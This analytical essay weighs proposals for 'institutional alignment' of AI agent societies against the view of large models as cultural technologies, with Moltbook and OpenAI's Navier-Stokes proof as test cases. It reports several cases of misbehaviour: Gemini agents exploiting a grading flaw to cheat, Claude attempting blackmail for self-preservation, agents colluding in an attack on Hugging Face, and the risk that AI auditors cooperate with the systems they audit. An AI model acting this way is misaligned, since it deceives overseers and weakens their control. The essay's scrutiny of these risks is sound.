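The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds" of papers that gather around a popular topic but interact little with one another. This is a useful warning for designers of a society of agents, because a million copies working on the same problem could also be a lonely crowd. But the study is only an analogy, because it concerns human scientists, most of whom used much older tools than language models, and they converged because of where the data were. The contraction was also not large, at 4.63%.

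The best reply to the worry about copies is that a model is only one part of an agent. Antikythera's *Agentworld*, a 2026 research programme on centaur societies, describes an agent as an assembly of a model with a persona, memory, skills, tools and permissions. Two copies that have read different documents for a month will have different information and may reach different conclusions. These differences work well when the difficulty is finding information, but less well when the model is wrong, because a copy acting as devil's advocate shares the error. Using models from several developers would help, though many of them learned from much the same text.

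### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had few set tasks or rules, whereas researchers chose both in the experiments on teams. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas watched it grow to 1.5 million agents. In Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior*, they describe how the agents founded a parody religion called "Crustafarianism", issued joke cryptocurrencies, debated their own rights and proposed private channels. They sent their own agent to study the others as an anthropologist might, and it came back with a vocabulary that included "session-death", for the end of a chat, and "prompt-thrownness", for an agent's abrupt arrival in the middle of a text. They took the site as a sign that intelligence can grow through interaction, "more like a city than a solitary brain", though by their own account it had become a "spam-choked moonscape" in little more than a week.

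The vocabulary is weak evidence of a new culture. "Thrownness" is a term from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose work is in language models' training data, and the anthropologist was a language model too. The number of agents is also a poor measure of the number of independent participants. *The Silicon Interior* reports nearly a hundred agents for every human observer. The security firm Wiz examined the site's exposed database in February 2026 and found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post, so some of the apparent society of agents may have been people using scripts.

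Even so, Evans and his co-authors drew a lesson about safety from Moltbook. They proposed "social alignment", in which agents quickly develop their own norms against harmful behaviour such as spamming. Moltbook gives this idea little support, since spam ruined it. They acknowledge that its decline holds lessons for designing healthier societies, and in the same piece they already call for "institutional templates". By March, in *Science*, these templates had become their main proposal, under the name of institutional alignment. People would design roles and rules and then fit agents into them, instead of relying on the agents' own norms to keep order.

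The essay cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for institutional alignment, but her work falls between institutional and social alignment. She studied communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation without a central authority or private ownership. The members often wrote the rules themselves, as in social alignment. But the arrangements that lasted also had clear limits on who could take part, monitors who watched for violations, and penalties that grew with repeated offences. Moltbook, which had 1.5 million accounts, had very few such limits, monitors or penalties.

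### Roles instead of parents

Evans and colleagues compare RLHF, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child. They consider RLHF "fundamentally dyadic and unable to scale to billions of agents". They argue that human societies do not depend on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In their view, AI agents need digital equivalents of these roles.

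The point about scale is mistaken as stated. A developer trains a model once, and every agent that runs on it inherits the training, whether there are ten agents or ten billion. In this respect RLHF scales far better than parenting. As a digital equivalent of courts and markets, the essay cites Constitutional AI, which is also a method for training a single model, using feedback that an AI gives according to written principles.

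A stronger version of the criticism is that raters judge one answer at a time, while some harms appear only when agents interact. A thousand trading agents might each follow a sensible strategy and still cause a crash together, which no rating of a single answer would reveal. This is a good reason to supplement training with institutions, but not to train models less carefully.

Institutions also need members who will mostly keep to their roles. Courts require judges to have years of legal education, and they can remove judges and punish jurors who take bribes. A Google DeepMind experiment shows what may happen without such support. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread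 in 27 minutes. In all, 14% cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Le Fil IA's *DeepMind teste 100 agents IA dans une simulation* (2026), an automated French summary of another news report, adds that the objectors organised protests and called for a boycott of the false proofs. They failed because they had no way to enforce the rules.

This experiment arguably supports the view of Evans and colleagues. The instruction not to cheat wasn't enough, and the agents who objected needed an institution, such as a referee with the power to reject proofs. But a referee would have helped only if it had behaved more like the whistleblowers than the cheats, which depends at least partly on how its developers trained it. The experiment also showed that agents from one family of models can split into opposing camps, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee that they will all go wrong together.

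### Who audits the auditors

The essay's most specific proposals concern government. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, which means rejecting one group of applicants far more often than another, even if no rule mentions the group. A court's system might check whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would also check the government's. Without such systems, Evans and colleagues write, the US Securities and Exchange Commission would be sending business graduates "armed with Excel spreadsheets" to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

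The essay is right that a regulator needs tools comparable to those of the firms it regulates. But it offers a choice between AI auditors and graduates with spreadsheets, and leaves out the obvious third option of a centaur, a human investigator with good AI tools. The proposal also needs legal powers that the essay does not discuss, because even a very capable AI system at the labour department can't audit a company's hiring algorithm if the company refuses to hand over the records.

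A harder problem is that the auditor and the system it audits may run on the same model. The auditor might then overlook the mistakes it is meant to find, or the two might recognise a common interest and cooperate against the people who rely on them. Agents can work together in ways their developers did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, who wanted power to check power. But the argument in the Federalist paper they cite rests on ambition. Officials defend their own branch of government because their careers and pride depend on it, and an AI auditor has no career. The essay instead proposes giving each system "distinct, explicitly invested values", such as due process or equity, which would have to be instilled through training.

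A government could reduce the risk by requiring that an auditor run on a different developer's model, by planting known violations to see whether the auditor reports them, and by having people recheck a random sample of its decisions. Human auditors also share blind spots, because they often went to the same schools and worked for the same firms, but auditing is still worth having. These measures depend on real differences between models, so they would be weaker in a market with only two or three leading developers.

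The claim that roles matter more than who fills them is hardest to defend when it comes to responsibility. Bratton and colleagues also hold that performance does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group occupies a role. Neely accepts this for the quality of the work but not for accountability, because whoever fills a role, "someone named has to own the system that fills it". If a chain of agents wrongly cancels a family's benefits, each may have followed its instructions correctly, and the agents that made the decision may no longer exist.

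Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but they don't say which roles need a human. Their comparison with companies offers a partial answer, since the law already holds a company responsible for harm that no single employee intended. In *The Silicon Interior* they also suggest that agents might act through limited liability companies, which would make them "both empowered and accountable". A victim could then sue the company. But a company made up only of agents might own very little, and if it lost in court, its agents could copy themselves and start another.

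## How this fits with the view of large models as cultural and social technologies

Roles, auditors and companies made up of AI agents make sense only if agents can act in some meaningful way. A year before the *Science* essay, Evans had co-written an article in the same journal that was much more sceptical that they can. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents. They grouped the models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know. Evans's co-authors were Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University.

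### What a language model has in common with a price

Farrell and colleagues think large models are both cultural and social technologies. A cultural technology, such as print or internet search, gives people access to information that others have produced. A social technology, such as a market or a government bureaucracy, reorganises information so that large numbers of people can coordinate.

The comparison with markets draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a big copper mine floods. The price of copper rises and a wire manufacturer uses less of it, though nobody at the factory has heard about the mine. The price summarises many facts about supply and demand, much as official statistics summarise information for governments. These summaries are "lossy", meaning that they discard information nobody can recover from the summary alone, and the loss can be harmful. Before the 2008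 financial crisis, central banks tracked a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

A language model builds a lossy summary of an enormous body of writing as it learns to predict the next word. Farrell and colleagues compare this summary to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by dropping detail. People can use the summary in ways that no library catalogue allows, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

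The comparison also implies that models should be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, because developers train them to do well on average. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could make culture more uniform.

They contrast this with people and other animals, who can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. A large model, they write, only samples and generates text or images, and has no conception of truth and falsity. They conclude that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that scaling the current designs with more data and computing power won't change this. Because human brains have these abilities, they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't, but in March 2025 they thought such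 systems were still very far off.

### What the essay kept and what it changed

Evans and colleagues cite the article once, for the idea that AI holds human social intelligence "in externalized form". Farrell and colleagues also anticipated the essay's society of agents when they suggested building "society-like" ecologies in which different models, each encoding a different perspective, would debate and perhaps produce hybrid views. They wanted different models because they hoped to draw on the variety of human culture. Evans and colleagues rely much more on agents that copy themselves, which makes variety harder to get.

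Both pieces reject the idea of a single superhuman machine, but for nearly opposite reasons. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models aren't agents, while Evans and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of agents at first, and eventually trillions, interacting with eight billion people. Evans and colleagues also expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological, and they write that in a very real sense the explosion "is already here".

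The two pieces also give institutions different roles. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel law developed around print, and that deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed around markets. People had to fight for these restraints, often against those who profited from the technology. Evans and colleagues envision institutions with AI agents as members, and expect the software protocols through which agents delegate and check work to matter as much as any law. They say little about who owns the models, which Farrell and colleagues treat as a central problem because concentrated ownership makes it easier for a few firms to keep the gains.

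The citation suggests that Evans sees the essay as building on the article. He and his co-authors don't explain in the essay how the two fit together, and he doesn't seem to have done so elsewhere.

The essay appears to flatly contradict the article when it describes the members of the coming society as "socially intelligent minds". It can also easily be read as extending the article's account of what models contain, since a group of agents running on a model that has absorbed the records of courts, committees and laboratories might well be able to work like a committee or a laboratory. But the essay's argument requires the agents to be participants, and a model doesn't become a participant in a meeting by being able to write its minutes.

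A defender of Evans could most plausibly reconcile the two pieces by saying that they describe different things. A trading firm that responds to prices is an agent, even though a price is not. Similarly, the article could be right about a language model while the essay is right about a system that gives the model memory, tools and a task. Farrell and colleagues distinguished large models from "more agentive systems". Much of what has made AI more agent-like since then, such as adding tools and training models on the results of their own attempts, is also not scaling in their sense.

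It doesn't reconcile everything, though. The essay describes a society "debating inside every reasoning model", a claim about single models. Reasoning models already existed when the article came out, and Farrell and colleagues didn't exempt them from their argument, remarking that even these models regularly start from a dialogue with a human user. So either Evans has changed his mind about models or the essay uses "society" and "mind" loosely. The second is quite possible, because the study behind the claim didn't settle whether a reasoning trace involves more than one mind.

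They also disagree about people. Evans and colleagues say human intelligence is already a collective property, not an individual one. Farrell and colleagues say cultural and social technologies would be useless without individuals who can discover things and form new goals, since there is no point in imitating others if nobody innovates. By that argument, the Sumerian grain accounts were a useful summary, like a price, but no more intelligent than the scribe who kept them. Distinguishing models from agents doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it isn't about AI.

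### Homer with a computer

Evans's co-authors have kept and developed the 2025 view. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) set out four perspectives on the idea and noted that even Sam Altman was playing down talk of human-level AI. By July 2026, however, Altman was talking about living in the singularity.

In March 2026, the month the essay appeared, Shalizi gave a talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), that reached a very different conclusion. He argued that generative AI retrieves and synthesises information by formula. Human culture is also fairly formulaic, which he thinks is fine, and formulas come from tradition. He therefore calls AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". The phrase suggests that AI, like an artificial limb, can extend what a person does without being a person.

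The obvious difficulty for this view is that AI agents now do things. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) address it in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which first ran in the *Economist* in October. They start with the historian Jacques Barzun's 1959 distinction between intelligence, the live, restless ability of a person, and intellect, which is what intelligence leaves behind in books, methods and institutions for others to use. A mathematician with a new idea, for example, can put together results that other people have left in different parts of the "house of intellect".

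Stored knowledge doesn't do anything by itself, so Shalizi and Farrell add a second idea, from Albert Lord's 1960 study of epic singers in Yugoslavia. The singers couldn't read, but they could perform for hours. Lord found that they had learned stock characters, phrases and situations, which they recombined at each performance instead of reciting thousands of memorised lines. Shalizi and Farrell think a language model does this with almost everything people have written down. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a "harness", an ordinary computer program that carries out the model's instructions and reports what happened. The report becomes part of the text, and the model continues from there.

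In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) says that this account builds on the work with Gopnik and Evans, and that AI "really isn't" an individual intelligence in the making. He and Shalizi are describing the same systems as Evans and colleagues, which are agents that use tools to act on the world. But they interpret these agents as animated culture, while Evans and colleagues interpret them as minds.

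Shalizi and Farrell's account has an advantage in explaining why agents misbehave. If a model continues stories, it may slip from one role into another. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, and the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent had apparently stopped after realising what it was taking part in, then rejoined when another agent told it to "GO". Shalizi and Farrell read this as a jump to a different storyline. An agent that has taken the role of auditor might drop it just as easily, which is a risk for institutional alignment.

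Shalizi and Farrell's account is much weaker as an explanation of success. They say that human mathematicians also reach new ideas by combining other people's. If agents do the same and check the results, it isn't obvious what "live" intelligence adds, and almost any achievement could count as recombination after the fact. They would need to name something that agents built this way should be unable to do.

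Gopnik has come closest to doing that. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, she argued that AI is a cultural technology and not a form of intelligence. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) used stories about a golem, a digital child and stone soup to mark out AI's limits. In the last of these, a folk tale, a traveller promises to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply the real ingredients. The tale suits the 2025 article's argument that the algorithms matter less than the libraries, websites and human workers behind them. Children are a natural test for her because they learn by acting on the world and revising their ideas, two abilities that large models lack, according to the article.

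### Ten thousand agents and a problem about fluids

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which offers a way to compare the two views. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

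According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. All the agents ran on one unreleased model, and they could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that blow-up never happens and others that it does.

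About 100 agents first solved a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex software to collect each group's best insights, and passed them to other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write a version that a computer could check.

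Shalizi and Farrell see this as an application of accumulated mathematical culture. They endorse the mathematician Nestor Guillen's description of OpenAI's agents as "wrappers" around an older cultural technology, the stored knowledge of mathematics. Guillen wrote most of his essay, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), in August, before the result, so his argument is mainly about language models in general. He thinks mathematicians should take communal pride when a model produces a good new idea, because the model is drawing on what they built. In a note added after the announcements, he said that the credit given to two earlier mathematicians supported his view.

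The two were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI and a rival team that also used AI both relied heavily on the pair's work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and add them together so that the combined solution blows up. The outside force was smooth in each layer, but adding the layers could make it irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI teams got past this last obstacle.

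The cultural view explains where the strategy came from, but it explains less about the final step, which nobody had written down. Shalizi and Farrell answer that agents combine ideas and test them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. But the agents had reached their proof before the 17 hours of formal checking began. They could run code, so they may have tested parts of it in Lean along the way. Even so, they could evidently tell good arguments from bad ones well enough to finish, which is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that models have no conception of truth and falsity. They also revised their approach as results came in, but OpenAI's staff chose the goal.

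The agents' choice of approach is also puzzling if, as the article predicts, models do best with what is common. Most researchers on the problem used computer simulations, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were outsiders because they didn't. A system drawn to the most common pattern might have followed the majority. OpenAI doesn't explain how its agents settled on their approach, but telling groups to explore different ones may have counteracted this tendency. If so, the result supports the article's suggestion about society-like ecologies.

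It also looks like support for the 2026 essay, though the essay came out six months earlier and Evans and colleagues have not themselves applied it to this work. The work involved a division of labour, groups with opposing aims, and an exchange of partial results, all directed by people, which is close to what the essay calls a centaur. But agents could write only to members of their own group, and exchange between groups depended on OpenAI's staff and their software, so the arrangement was more like a centrally managed research institute than a self-organising society.

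On Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the writing was the agents' own work rather than conversation. These figures don't show how much the messages mattered, because even a few could have made a great difference, for instance by stopping hundreds of agents from pursuing a dead end.

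They also can't show how much the organisation mattered compared with the model. OpenAI calls its new model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the effort. It reports no trial in which a single agent, or 10,000 that couldn't communicate, had the same computing budget. Without such a trial, someone who believes in a single powerful mind can argue that the better model produced the result and the agents only saved time. The Google and MIT experiments on agent teams give that objection some support, because model quality mattered more in them than the number of agents.

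Two weeks after the proof was announced, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had told NPR they weren't learning much from the proof. This is awkward for the cultural view, which defines large models by their usefulness to people who want to draw on what others know. Here the agents drew on that knowledge, and people received an answer they didn't yet understand. Guillen has a reply, taken from the mathematician William Thurston. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians absorb proofs and find new uses for them, and the next advances depend on that work. The essay gives no comparable reason why people should need to understand what a society of agents has found.

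The cultural view also explains much better why the result caused a quarrel. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from the pair's use of its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Farrell and colleagues had described this kind of conflict in 2025, in which people who produce knowledge and firms that distribute it need each other, but each side gains when the other gets less. The essay calls every parameter of a model a "compressed residue of communicative exchange" but doesn't discuss what the people whose exchanges trained the model might be owed.
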